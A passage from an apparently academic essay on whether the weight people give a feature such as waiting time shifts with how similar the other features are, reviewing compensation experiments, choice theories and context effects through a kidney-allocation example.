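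The averages from all these experiments are as follows, where "separate groups" means that each person saw only one pair:

| Experiment | People | Same good | Different goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues, delay, separate groups | 300 | $4.63 | $0.46 |
| Read and colleagues, delay, separate groups | 305 | $6.07 | $0.57 |
| Read and colleagues, risk, separate groups | 319 | $6.10 | $1.33 |
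| Yamamoto and colleagues, US, separate groups | 768 | $5.53 | $3.67 |
| Yamamoto and colleagues, Japan, separate groups | 701 | ¥283 | ¥57 |
| Yamamoto and colleagues, US, same people | 208 | $5.87 | $4.91 |
| Yamamoto and colleagues, Japan, same people | 206 | ¥311 | ¥251 |

The payment for different goods is lower in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. In the two earlier delay experiments, the effect of delay was about nine tenths smaller when the goods differed. In the American groups of 2025, it was a third smaller. For the two countries together, the difference between separate groups was about $2.08 (counting ¥100 as $1), or roughly 0.17 standard deviations, about half the earlier estimates. Yamamoto and colleagues mention that the new goods were less luxurious and that the methods had changed. They also excluded 79 Americans who had given extreme answers to test questions,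 a rule the earlier experiments did not have. None of this fully explains the drop, and the larger samples probably give the better estimate.

When the same people saw all four pairs, the gap shrank further, to $0.96 in the United States and ¥60 in Japan. The gap in Japan was not statistically significant by itself, although two earlier trials there with the same design had found significant gaps. The gap shrank mostly because the cross-good payments rose, while the same-good payments hardly changed. Yamamoto and colleagues argue that seeing the same-good pairs drew people's attention to time, which then counted for more in the other pairs too. People may also have noticed that the questions were related and tried to answer consistently. The comparison between the two designs is uncertain (p = 0.067 in the main analysis).

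This second design also shows how each person responded, which a comparison of separate groups cannot do. Of the 208 Americans, 109 asked for less on average when the goods differed, 70 asked for more and 29 asked for the same. In Japan the numbers were 113, 55 and 38. Random error around fixed values should push people in either direction about equally often, so the imbalance is evidence of a pattern. However, a third of the Americans asked for more, so the effect was not universal. The researchers found no clear sign that the effect depended on people's general patience, score on a short reasoning test or social status.

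Yamamoto and colleagues also list two older, previously unpublished studies with larger effects than any in the table. In one of them, which used a camera and headphones, the average was $14.29 for the same good and −$5.88 for different goods. The negative average means that people had to be paid to take the earlier good. Giving delay less weight can only reduce its effect to zero, so chance or something other than a reduced weight must account for part of that result. McDonald and Read took part in all of the published experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

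### Habits of answering

The payments themselves might explain the result. Cubitt and colleagues considered what would happen if everyone asked for $10, however much they preferred one option. With the same good, 84% of people preferred the earlier option, so the average would be 0.84 × $10 − 0.16 × $10, or about $6.80. With different goods, 56% did, so the average would be about $1.30. This habit, which has nothing to do with weights, would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found.

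This was a serious possibility, since 23% of people switched at the $10 row. The researchers replied that the average payment, ignoring the sign, varied from $14.28 and $9.22 for the cross-good pairs to $8.00 and $6.10 for the same-good pairs, as one would expect if people were responding to how much they preferred an option. They also found that when they removed everyone who had switched at $10, the estimated difference was still between about $3.90 and $5.70, although the lower estimates were no longer significant at the 5% level. The 2023 design removed the visible list, so people had no middle row to drift towards.

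A milder version of the problem remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone values the chocolates $12 more than the pen, and that waiting lowers the value of either by $4. The chocolates now are then worth $16 more than the pen later, and the pen now is worth $8 less than the chocolates later. Someone who asked for the full difference would ask for $16 and −$8, which add up to $8, the same as two payments of $4 when the goods are the same. But if this person asks for the full difference only up to $10 and for half of anything above it, the payments become $13 and −$8, which add up to $5. The cost of waiting seems to have dropped by more than a third, although its weight has not changed.

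Read and colleagues consider payments that flatten out like this implausible, because each extra dollar would have to be worth more than the last. That is a fair reply to the economic version of the objection, but flattening seems less strange as a habit of answering questions. Many people may think of $10 or $15 as generous for this sort of inconvenience and not consider asking for much more. The flattening would have to be extreme to explain the earlier experiments, with a further dollar's worth of preference raising the payment by only about ten cents among people with strong tastes. Less extreme flattening would be enough to explain the American results of 2025, which my invented example nearly reproduces.

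One could check this by offering options that differ greatly in value but not in kind, such as ten chocolates now or sixty later. If large differences in value alone reduced the effect of delay, flattened payments would be the more likely explanation. Read and colleagues predict that delay would matter less in a choice between a moped now and a BMW later because the two differ in kind, not because the BMW is better. But their experiments used goods of similar price and didn't test the effects of kind and value separately.

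Choice noise is a less promising explanation, because people's answers were, if anything, more consistent when they compared different goods. If unlike goods were harder to compare, those answers should have been more erratic, and the estimated payments might have drifted towards zero. In the first of the 2023 experiments, all 40 answers fitted a single payment for 62% of people who compared different goods and 57% of those who compared the same good. In the experiment on risk, the figures were 76% and 69%.

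The researchers also measured patience in the usual way, by asking people to choose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. These choices predicted the payments people asked for when the good was the same, but not reliably when the goods differed. This would be expected if delay counted for less between unlike goods, but the evidence is weak. Payments across goods also depend on whether someone prefers chocolates or pens, and those tastes could hide a connection with patience even if delay kept its full weight.

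### More differences or larger ones?

When P17 said that the other factors were "closer to one another", P17 was talking about the size of the differences, because the two patients still differed on every feature in the table of likely comparisons. The compensation experiments varied both the number and the size of the differences. Two identical pens at different dates differ in one way, while a pen and a box of chocolates differ in countless ways, most of them large. Read and colleagues explain their results mainly by the number of features that differ, but because number and size varied together, the experiments don't show which one matters. The gambles of 1992 are closer to P17's case, because chance and prize differed in every pair and only the sizes of the gaps varied, but those are also the experiments that small-difference dismissal can explain.

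One could separate the two by taking a pair that matches exactly on some feature and introducing a tiny difference there. This adds one difference but hardly moves the options further apart. The other features should lose weight if the number of differences matters, and almost nothing should change if only their size does. In *Adding Small Differences Can Increase Similarity and Choice* (2013), Kim, Novemsky and Dhar found that a small difference can make two options seem more alike than an exact match does. They suggest that people barely notice a feature on which the options are identical, whereas a small difference draws attention to how close the options are. They measured judgments of similarity and readiness to choose, not the weights of the other features, but their result shows that more matched features do not always make options seem more similar.

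Weights can also change for reasons outside the pair. Ritov (2000), in *The Role of Expectations in Comparisons*, varied how often a component appeared in a series of objects and how often the objects shared it, and found that people gave more weight to components they did not expect. In a survey where most patients had waited equally long, a gap in waiting time might therefore count for more because it was unusual. Cubitt and colleagues describe an experiment by Malkoc and others in which people first compared either two similar digital cameras or a digital camera and a film camera. Everyone then stated how much they would need to be paid to wait for a digital camera. Although both groups answered the same question, those who had compared the similar pair were more sensitive to the length of the delay, so the earlier comparison had influenced the weight they gave to time. An experimenter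 who shows people many pairs in a row would need to vary their order to avoid mistaking such an effect for a response to the current pair.

P17's report of a clear difference is compatible with the two groups' similar ratings of the importance of delay in the compensation experiments. Each participant in those groups had seen only one kind of pair and had nothing to compare it with, whereas P17 was comparing two decisions made minutes apart. The similar ratings count against the idea that people can judge a weight in isolation, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could detect a shift between two pairs.

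None of these experiments involved a moral choice. Participants chose things they would like to have themselves, and could put a price on giving them up. Someone allocating a kidney has nothing to gain, and it would be offensive to measure in money how strongly they prefer one patient. Life-years could be used instead, but they are also one of the patients' features, so their weight might shift along with that of waiting time. Delay and risk are also unusual features because they affect everything else about an option. A pen that comes in two months brings all its benefits two months late, whereas years on a waiting list are just one more fact about a patient. Read and colleagues expect the effect to hold for any feature, such as a car's wheels or a job's danger, but they tested only delay and risk.

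## What could make weights shift, and towards which features?

Psychologists and economists have proposed many explanations of why a feature's weight might change from one comparison to the next. In some, a wide gap makes each unit of the feature count for more, and in others it makes each unit count for less. Most come from research on gambles and shopping, but one can apply them to the two kidney pairs from the first section.

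With fixed weights, B's four extra years of waiting are worth 0.6 in both pairs, and A's advantages in Pair 2 are worth 1.5 for life-years and 0.5 for dependants. Each year of waiting is worth the same as 1.5 life-years, and this is the rate to compare the theories against.

### Attention to what differs

In Houston and Sherman's 1995 "cancellation and focus" model, people first cancel the features that two options share and then focus on what remains. Read and colleagues apply the model to the child choosing between two bicycles. The child cancels everything the bicycles have in common, is left with the bell, and chooses the bicycle that has one.

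Cancelling can't shift a weight by itself, because features with equal values also drop out of the additive model, so any shift has to come from the focus. In Pair 1 all of the focus goes to waiting time, while in Pair 2 three features remain. In this account, people also start from one option and concentrate on what is distinctive about it, so the weight of waiting in Pair 2 might depend on which patient they considered first. This idea suits lists of separate good and bad points better than kidney patients, since a gap of four years is both an advantage for B and a drawback for A.

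Shared features may not cancel completely either. In *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, Birnbaum (2010) tested whether people's choices between gambles changed when a value shared by both gambles was replaced with another shared value. For most people, the shared value mattered. This is less surprising for gambles than it would be for patients, because the chance of winning multiplies the value of the prize, while a patient's number of dependants doesn't multiply their years spent waiting.

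Read and colleagues call their explanation attentional dilution and base it on three principles. The more attention a feature gets, the more it adds to the payment a person would need. Attention is limited, so each additional feature leaves less, on average, for the others. People attend only to features on which the options differ, and they attend more to large differences and to features they already consider important.

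The simplest version divides attention equally among the features that differ. Waiting gets all the attention in Pair 1 and a third of it in Pair 2, so its weight falls from 0.15 to 0.05. But the weights of life-years and dependants also fall to a third of their usual size. A year of waiting is still worth 1.5 life-years, but A's lead shrinks from 1.4 to about 0.47, so A wins 61% of the time instead of 80%. A proportional fall in all the weights can't be distinguished from extra noise, in this case three times the usual amount.

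The third principle makes the dilution unequal. Suppose each feature's share of attention is proportional to what its gap is worth. In Pair 2, waiting then gets 0.6 / 2.6, or 23%, and life-years get 58%. Their weights fall to 0.035 and 0.058, respectively. Unlike equal dilution, this changes the trade-off rate, so a year of waiting is worth only 0.6 life-years.

Kim, Novemsky and Dhar, however, suggest in *Adding Small Differences Can Increase Similarity and Choice* that small differences attract more attention than exact matches. If so, giving A one extra life-year in Pair 1 might take more attention away from waiting than its value of 0.1 would lead us to expect.

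### Large gaps that count for more

The trade-off rate in the last example changed because the large gap in life-years attracted attention. A limit on attention isn't necessary for that. In the focusing theory that Kőszegi and Szeidl published in 2013, an option's value in a particular choice is

g(Δ₁) × v₁ + g(Δ₂) × v₂ + …

where v₁ is what the option's first feature is ordinarily worth and Δ₁ is the difference in worth between the best and the worst option on that feature. The function g increases, so features with a wide range get extra weight.

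The simplest choice is g(Δ) = Δ. Waiting is then multiplied by 0.6 in both pairs, because the gap in waiting is the same in both. Life-years in Pair 2 are multiplied by 1.5, so a year of waiting is worth 0.6 life-years instead of 1.5. This is the same rate as with unequal dilution, but here the weight of waiting doesn't change between the pairs. Strictly speaking, this isn't a weight shift, because the weight of waiting doesn't depend on the gaps in other features.

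The difference matters for the test with Pair 3, where A's extra life-years must make up for three dependants and four years of waiting. With fixed weights, A needs a lead of 21 life-years. With g(Δ) = Δ, every gap counts as its square, and A needs about 16, because √(1.5² + 0.6²) is 1.62. An answer well below 21 would be evidence against fixed weights, but wouldn't show whether waiting had lost weight or the large gap in life-years had gained it.

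Focusing could also explain the compensation experiments even if delay loses no weight. A payment is also a difference between the options, so each dollar of a large payment would count for more than each dollar of a small one. The person in the earlier example values the chocolates $12 more than the pen, and waiting costs them $4, so the payments for the same good add up to $8. With different goods, the chocolates now are ahead of the pen later by 12² + 4² = 160, which a payment of $12.65 offsets. The chocolates later are ahead of the pen now by 12² − 4² = 128, which a payment of −$11.31 offsets. These two payments add up to only $1.34. Focusing thus implies the flattened payments that Read and colleagues considered implausible.

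Contrast weighting allows both kinds of influence. In the formula that Mellers and colleagues fitted to their gambles, the weights are exponents. The strength of preference for gamble X over gamble Y increases with

u(X)^α × s(X)^β − u(Y)^α × s(Y)^β

where u is the subjective value of the prize and s the subjective chance of winning it. In 1992 α depended only on the gap between the prizes and β only on the gap between the chances. That was enough to explain the students' answers to the three gambles X, Y and Z in the previous section, where Y and Z offered nearly the same chance of winning. With the fitted values, X leads Y by 0.056 and Z by 0.065, while Y leads Z by 0.076, so the preference for Y over Z comes out strongest, as it did among the students. If the chance had kept its larger weight in the comparison of Y with Z, Y's lead would have been only 0.009.

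In Mellers and Biagini's 1994 version, a feature's weight also depends on the gap in the other feature, so the weight of the prize also falls as the chances move apart. For the patients, the theory's own-gap effect gives waiting the same weight in both pairs, because waiting differs by four years in each. The effect of the other gaps lowers that weight in Pair 2, where those gaps are wide, as P17's remark would suggest.

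Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's salience theory works by ranking. A feature is salient for an option if the option's value, x, is far from the average of the available options, m. One common measure is

|x − m| / (x + m)

The most salient feature gets the largest weight. The second gets its usual weight multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1, and the third gets its usual weight multiplied by δ². All the weights are then rescaled. Suppose that in Pair 2, A has waited 10 years and B 14, A would gain 25 life-years and B 10, and A has one dependant and B none. Waiting has a salience of 0.09 for A and 0.08 for B, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 for life-years and 0.33 and 1 for dependants. Waiting therefore ranks third, down from first in Pair 1. If δ is one half, its weight before rescaling is a quarter of what it was in Pair 1, and a year of waiting is worth 0.75 life-years.

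The starting values matter as well as the gaps. If A had only just joined the list and B had waited four years, waiting would score 1 for A and 0.33 for B and would outrank life-years for both. This flexibility makes it hard to say what the theory predicts. In *Pairwise Normalization*, which presents a rival theory, Landry and Webb (2019) compared what several theories predict for eight well-known patterns of choice. They judged that, for seven of the eight, salience theory can predict either the pattern or its opposite.

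Attention may also depend on more than the options being compared. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, suggest that people categorize a new problem by its resemblance to problems they have solved before, and that this determines which features they attend to. A person reminded of a queue might give waiting a lot of weight in both kidney pairs, while a person reminded of an emergency ward might look first at life-years. Two people could then weigh the same pair differently, and describing it differently could suddenly change one person's weights.

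### Treating close values as equal

Ariel Rubinstein's 1988 similarity rule uses no weights in its main steps. It applies to choices between two gambles, each offering some chance of a prize. If one gamble has both the better chance and the bigger prize, people choose it. Otherwise, if the gambles seem similar on only one of these features, people choose the gamble that is better on the other. If neither step decides the choice, they use some other method, which the rule doesn't specify.

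The rule accounts for a well-known inconsistency that Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, describe with these gambles:

| | Smaller prize | Larger prize | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High chances | 90% chance of $3,000 | 45% chance of $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Low chances | 2% chance of $3,000 | 1% chance of $6,000 | $6,000 |

In both rows, the larger prize is twice the smaller and half as likely to be won. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the value of its prize multiplied by the chance of winning. Dividing both chances in the first row by 45 gives the second row and doesn't change which gamble is worth more, so people should choose the same prize in both. Rubinstein conjectured that 2% and 1% seem similar, so people choose based on the prize, whereas 90% and 45% clearly differ.

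This is close to what P17 said. The gap between the prizes is $3,000 in both rows, yet the prize matters more when the chances are close together. But a value-based model also produces the majority choices, without a rule about comparisons, if people regard a 1% chance as much more than half as good as a 2% chance, and a 45% chance as about half as good as a 90% chance.

For the kidney patients, the rule gives B the kidney in Pair 1, where B is at least as good as A on every feature. In Pair 2, the result depends on whether four years seems a small gap. If it does, the remaining differences all favor A, who gets the kidney. If not, the main steps give no answer. Either way, the rule doesn't gradually reduce the weight of waiting.

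Such all-or-nothing choices seem uncommon, at least with gambles. Birnbaum tested the related idea that once an important feature has settled a choice, no change in the others can overturn it. People's choices systematically contradicted this, and most people combined the effects of two changes that were each too small to reverse a choice alone. He treats Rubinstein's rule more favorably, as one of a family of models in which people add up differences but discount small ones.

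Ignoring small differences could be a sensible way to save effort. Adriani and Sonderegger (2019), in *Optimal similarity judgments in intertemporal choice (and beyond)*, imagine a planner who decides in advance which values a chooser will be able to tell apart. The planner wants the chooser to do well, but every distinction takes effort. The planner should make chances of 90% and 45% easier to tell apart than chances of 10% and 5%, because confusing the first two usually does more harm. This fits Rubinstein's explanation of the gambles.

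Adriani and Sonderegger's model assumes that whether two values seem alike doesn't depend on the other features, so it explains why people dismiss small differences but not why weights would shift. They justify the assumption by arguing that if the planner could take the other features into account, the best plan would let the chooser notice only a feature on which the better option was ahead, and nobody would ever see a trade-off.

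### Large gaps that count for less

Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein's theory of relative thinking uses the same kind of formula as Kőszegi and Szeidl's, but its g decreases, so each unit seems smaller when values are spread over a wide range. They also require g(Δ) × Δ to increase, so a larger advantage still counts for more in total.

The function g(Δ) = 1/√Δ, for example, meets both conditions. Waiting again has the same weight in both kidney pairs, but each life-year in Pair 2 now counts for less because the gap in life-years is wide. A year of waiting becomes worth 2.4 life-years, compared with 0.6 under focusing. The two theories differ even more on Pair 3. A would need a lead of about 40 life-years to match the other option under this function, compared with 21 under fixed weights and 16 under focusing.

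Somerville (2020), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested focusing against relative thinking in a laboratory by varying the prices of high-quality and low-quality versions of several products. Suppose a shopper can buy a plain mug for $10, a fine one for $20, or nothing. Raising the price of the fine mug to $40 doubles the range of prices. If focusing is right, each dollar should now count for more, which makes the plain mug less attractive compared with buying nothing. If relative thinking is right, each dollar should count for less, and more people should buy.

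Somerville found that price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts. He estimated that the average participant would pay around 17% more when the choice included an extra option that should have been irrelevant. This sizeable effect is hard to reconcile with focusing.

The compensation experiments suggest the opposite. If g(Δ) = 1/√Δ, each dollar of a large payment counts for less, and the person who values the chocolates $12 more than the pen would ask for $29.86 in one of the cross-good pairs and −$2.14 in the other. The sum is almost $28, far more than the $8 for the same good, but every experiment found a smaller sum for different goods than for the same good. Relative thinking can't be the only influence on those payments. Both sets of results may still be right, because Somerville changed the range by changing what else was on sale, while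 Cubitt, Read and their colleagues changed the options being compared. People might use the full range of prices to judge whether a dollar is a lot, and still concentrate on large differences when they compare two things.

People also seem to differ. Medin and colleagues had 58 people judge which of two figures was more like a third. One figure was much closer to the third on a single dimension, such as angle, and the other was somewhat closer on two. Each person made 144 judgments. Twenty people chose the figure that was much closer on one dimension more than 90 times, and four chose it fewer than 54 times. If people had added up the differences with fixed weights, the expected number outside those limits would have been less than one. Most of the clear cases therefore look like focusing and a few look like relative thinking, though judging likeness isn't the same as choosing.

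Landry and Webb's pairwise normalization starts from the way nerve cells respond. A cell can fire only so fast, so the brain has to fit large and small quantities into the same limited range, and many experiments suggest that it does so by representing one quantity relative to another. In their theory, each feature of option X contributes

x / (x + y)

to X's value, where x and y are what the feature is worth in X and in the other option, Y. X's lead on that feature is thus (x − y) / (x + y). With waits of ten and 14 years, B leads on waiting by 4/24, or 0.17, in both kidney pairs. With 25 and ten life-years, A leads on life-years by 15/35, or 0.43. If A would gain 40 life-years and B 25, the gap would still be 15, but A's lead would fall to 0.23. People show a similar habit when they drive twenty minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but won't do it to save $5 on a $125 jacket.

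In the kidney example, the basic formula can't represent someone who generally cares more about life-years than about waiting, because multiplying x and y by the same weight doesn't change the ratio. Also, when options have only two features, X wins whenever the product of its two values is larger than Y's. The size of the winner's lead depends on the comparison, but the choices are the same as those of a person who gives each option a fixed value. Landry and Webb present the basic version as a demonstration and also examine one with an adjustable parameter.

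The formula does show how a feature can gain influence because the others are hard to compare. For example, one microwave might have 1,000 watts and a moisture sensor, and another 1,100 watts and an adjustable turntable. Each extra contributes 1 to the microwave that has it and 0 to the other, however much it is worth, so the extras cancel and the wattage decides. Landry and Webb cite evidence that people give more weight to features that both options have. The compensation experiments found that delay counts for less between a pen and a box of chocolates than between more similar items, although this reasoning might suggest the opposite, since the pen and the chocolates both have a delivery date and little else in common.

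In the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, which Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote introduced in 2014, evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. The evidence comes from differences on single features, and each difference has the weight

e^(−λ × gap)

so close values get the most attention. (The model allows one λ for advantages and another for disadvantages.) With a single λ of 1 and gaps measured by what they are worth, waiting has a weight of 0.55 in both pairs and life-years one of 0.22 in Pair 2, which makes a year of waiting worth 3.7 life-years. Unlike relative thinking, the formula also lets an advantage become too big for its own good. A gap worth 1 contributes 0.37, but a gap worth 1.5 contributes only 0.33. This seems an odd thing to believe about a choice between two patients, though the model's main purpose is to explain choices among three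 options. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) likewise derives the standard three-option effects from the assumption that people spend more time comparing similar options.

Eye movements support part of this idea. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) draws on experiments in which people looked back and forth most often between the most similar options, usually comparing them on one feature at a time. Its model therefore makes comparisons between close values more frequent. But people would learn little from comparing near matches, because in the model a 10% advantage wins a comparison only half the time, while a 20% advantage wins over 99% of the time. Any larger advantage still counts as a single win.

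This conflicts with the third principle of attentional dilution. If people look most often at close values, matching the patients more closely on life-years and dependants would draw attention to those features and away from waiting. P17 would then spend less time looking at waiting, even though waiting would still usually decide the choice. How often people look at a feature is evidently different from how much weight they give it, so eye-tracking alone can't show which theory is right.

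### Breaking a tie

A feature can also gain influence because two options are equally good overall, whether or not they are similar. Paul Slovic showed this in 1975 by having people fill in a missing value so that two options seemed equally good to them, and later asking them to choose between the two. They should have chosen each about half the time, but mostly picked the option that was better on the more important feature.

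Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect in 1988 and also found it in choices about public policy. About two thirds of people chose an expensive road safety program over a cheaper one that saved fewer lives. When others named the cost that would make the programs equally good, hardly any gave a figure high enough to justify that choice. People may favor the more important feature because it is the easiest reason to give when nothing else settles the choice. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues found a similar effect with apartments. The feature people judged more important affected their choices more than their ratings of attractiveness. They argue that people's underlying values can remain stable while the weights, or the way people combine those values, change with the task.

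Neither kidney pair is a tie, so the prominence effect makes no prediction about them. A tie would arise if A stood to gain six more life-years and B had waited four years longer, with everything else equal. Someone like P4, who put life-years first, should then choose A clearly more often than B. Choice noise alone wouldn't explain that difference. P13's use of waiting time in Comparison 3 was different because it was the only feature not yet counted.

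The effect can look like a weight shift if a researcher estimates weights from matching questions for one kind of pair and from choices for another. The more important feature would seem to gain weight in the choices, even if similarity had no influence.

### Which gap changes the weight?

Much of the disagreement comes from using "weight" to answer different questions. Focusing, relative thinking and the accumulator model describe what happens to a feature when its own gap widens. P17's remark was about the gaps in the other features, as are attentional dilution and the second half of Mellers and Biagini's theory. If changing the gap in life-years between two options changes the rate at which people trade life-years against waiting, we can't tell from the new rate whether the wider or narrower gap changed the weight on life-years or the weight on waiting.

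In focusing and relative thinking, the range also covers every option on offer. The range equals the gap when there are only two patients, but a shop with three products can widen the range of prices while keeping the difference between two of them the same, as Somerville's experiment did. His result can therefore be evidence against focusing without showing that a feature gains weight when two options are otherwise alike.

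An experiment could separate the effect of a feature's own gap from the effects of other gaps by setting B's four years of waiting against an advantage for A in weekly work hours. Both gaps would stay fixed, while the patients would be either identical on life-years and dependants or very different on them, with the differences balancing out. Under focusing and relative thinking, the same number of hours would make up for the wait in both cases. Equal dilution wouldn't change that number either, but it would make choices less reliable when the patients differed more. A change in the number of hours would be good evidence that gaps in other features affect the weight of waiting.

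The table gives each theory's prediction for the invented patients. With fixed weights, a year of waiting is worth 1.5 life-years. The other figures depend on the simple functions chosen above.

| Theory | What gives a feature more weight | Weight of waiting in Pair 2, compared with Pair 1 | Life-years per year of waiting in Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation and focus | Being distinctive of the option considered first | Probably lower, but depends on the starting point | Unclear |
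| Attentional dilution | Few other differences, a large gap of its own | Lower | 1.5 if attention is equal, 0.6 if it follows the gaps |
| Contrast weighting (1994) | A large gap of its own, small gaps elsewhere | Lower | Below 1.5 |
| Salience | Standing out from the average more than other features do | Lower for waits of 10 and 14 years | 0.75 |
| Focusing | A wide range of its own | Same | 0.6 |
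| Similarity rule | Differing clearly while other features seem alike | No weights; B wins Pair 1, and A wins Pair 2 if four years seems small | None |
| Relative thinking | A narrow range of its own | Same | 2.4 |
| Pairwise normalization | Low values of its own | Same | Depends on the starting values |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | A small gap of its own | Same | 3.7 |
| Prominence effect | Being the more important feature in a tie | No prediction | No prediction |

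## How does the shift resemble the effects of adding a third option?

Psychologists built several of these theories, including the accumulator model, to explain choices among three options. They have known since the 1970s that adding a third option can change people's preference between the original two, which they call a context effect. A weight shift seems closely related, because in both cases an option's appeal depends on what people compare it with. But a third option can also affect people in ways that have no equivalent when there are only two.

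### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, asked people which of several Covid-19 patients should get the only ventilator. All the patients would die without it. They differed in two ways:

| Patient | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Life expectancy after recovery |
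|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years |
| B | 21% | 15 years |
| D | 16% | 13 years |
| E | 16% | 22 years |

Some participants chose between A and B. Others could also choose D, who does worse than B on both features. Hardly anyone picked D, but adding D raised B's share of the choices from 38% to 48% among laypeople and from 37% to 45% among clinicians. This is the attraction effect, in which an option is chosen more often when people can also choose one that it beats on every feature. D doesn't help A in the same way, because A would live for less time than D.

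In the compromise effect, an option gains by becoming the middle one. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky offered students two Minolta cameras, priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and the students split evenly between them. When a second group could also choose a $469.99 model, the shares from cheapest to most expensive were 22%, 57% and 21%. The cheapest camera lost share and the middle one gained, although the middle one is more similar to the new model and would be expected to lose more buyers to it. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people give more weight to an option's disadvantages than to its advantages. This favors the middle camera, which has only small disadvantages compared with either of the others.

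A third option can also reduce the share of the option it resembles. Suppose half of a group prefers a cheap flat and half a large one, and then a second large flat, almost identical to the first, becomes available. The cheap flat might keep its 50% while the large ones get 25% each. This is the similarity effect. *Not Just for Consumers*, by Trueblood and three coauthors (2013), reports averages from the experiments with gambles and scholarship candidates that Tversky published in 1972. The option without a near-copy got 53% of the choices in pairs and 42% in sets of three. The Bradley-Terry model, extended to three options, would predict only 36% if the near-copy was as strong as the option it resembled.

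The similarity effect can occur without any change in weights. Everyone in the example has a fixed preference, and the new flat divides the people who like large flats. The attraction effect is harder to explain this way, since a person who prefers A to B has no reason to switch to B when D is added. Resemblance alone also doesn't determine which option gains, because D resembles B and raises B's share of choices, while the second large flat takes choices from the first.

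### Trade-offs people have just seen

Simonson and Tversky explain attraction by trade-off contrast, the idea that people judge a trade-off against others they have seen. They tested this with pairs of computers in which one had more memory but cost more. In the first three pairs, each extra kilobyte cost $4 for half of the students and 50 cents for the other half. Everyone then saw the same two pairs, in which each extra kilobyte cost $2. Students who had seen the high price chose the computer with more memory 52% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had seen the low price.

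A shopper might reasonably conclude from the earlier pairs that $2 was a good or a bad price. Such an inference is less plausible in a second experiment, in which students chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. People can't learn how much they want a book from the terms of other gifts. Each extra coupon meant giving up $10 in cash in the final pairs, and $5 or $15 in the earlier ones. After the $5 pairs, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% after the $15 pairs. In further experiments with computers and tires, a single earlier pair was enough to produce an effect of similar size.

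Relative thinking could also explain these results. It means that each unit counts for less when the range is wide, and the pairs with expensive memory had a wide range of prices. Simonson and Tversky reject this explanation, citing an experiment in which changing the trade-off had a significant effect but widening the range did not. A later meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee suggests that range does have some influence.

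Trade-off contrast can change a choice between two options, but the change comes from a pair seen earlier. Simonson and Tversky point out that a single pair contains only one trade-off, so there is nothing to contrast it with. In the main compensation experiments by Cubitt, Read and their colleagues, each person saw only one pair of goods, so earlier pairs can't explain the results.

It doesn't explain P17's remark very well either. If P17's last two comparisons were those in the first section's table, choosing the patient who had waited two years longer meant giving up five life-years in Comparison 2 and ten in Comparison 3. After considering giving up five life-years, P17 should have found giving up ten less attractive and given waiting time less weight. P17 reported the opposite, though the patients also differed in other ways.

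### Different rules of consistency

The standard objection to context effects is that they break rules about what may happen when the set of options grows. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, define two of these rules. Regularity requires that adding an option never raise the chance of choosing one that was already there:

P(B chosen from A, B and D) ≤ P(B chosen from A and B)

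The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter rule, which requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when a third option is added. The attraction effect breaks both rules, but the similarity effect breaks only this one, because the cheap flat's share doesn't rise.

A weight shift can't break either rule, because each rule applies to a set and a larger set that contains it. P17 was comparing two separate pairs of patients, and the doubt there is whether choices from different pairs are consistent with each other, as strong transitivity and the compensation test require.

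Both kinds of rule rest on a more general assumption called simple scalability. It gives each option a fixed strength, as the Bradley-Terry model does, but requires only that the chance of choosing an option rise with its own strength and fall as the others get stronger. For pairs, this implies the strong transitivity that the Berkeley students' ratings of gambles often violated. It also rules out attraction in sets of three, where people choose X more often beside a decoy that resembles X than beside one that resembles Y, and choose Y more often beside the decoy that resembles Y. Under simple scalability, the first result requires the decoy resembling X to be the weaker of the two, while the second requires it to be the stronger.

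D is irrelevant in a way that neither patient in a pair is, because nobody should give D the ventilator while B needs it. D therefore provides no reason to prefer B to A. In Pair 2, however, the 15-year gap in life-years that might reduce the weight of waiting is a difference between the two patients who need the kidney. So the argument that attraction is a mistake doesn't automatically apply to a weight shift.

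### How reliable are the effects?

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies and found that the attraction effect depended heavily on how they presented the options. In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Adding a 23% chance of $507, which has both a lower chance and a smaller prize than the riskier gamble, raised the riskier gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead of percentages, adding the third gamble raised that share only from 24% to 26%.

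Attraction was significant in four of the five comparisons that used only numbers, but in none of the 27 in which people could judge at least one feature more directly, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph. Sometimes the decoy seemed to make the better, similar option less popular. Offering a watery grape drink reduced the share of the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, although this drop could be due to chance. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate two of Simonson and Tversky's attraction experiments, one with pens and one with paper towels and tissues.

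Trueblood and colleagues (2013) found all three effects in a task with no numbers, in which students judged which of three rectangles was largest. The two main rectangles had equal areas, and the third was expected to shift choices toward one of them. That rectangle got 51% of the choices against 46% for its rival in the attraction experiment, 37% against 32% for similarity, and 42% against 40% for compromise. These differences are small, and the last was only marginally significant. They are still interesting because the students had no purchase to justify. But Frederick and colleagues found no attraction effect in a shorter version with 179 people.

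Numbers may matter less than how easily people can compare the options. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, note that the attraction effect is also large when graphs represent the numbers. Rath and colleagues argue that the decoy must be clearly worse than the option it is meant to help, but not clearly worse than the other one. A watery grape drink may not meet this condition, since many people would find it worse than both full-strength drinks.

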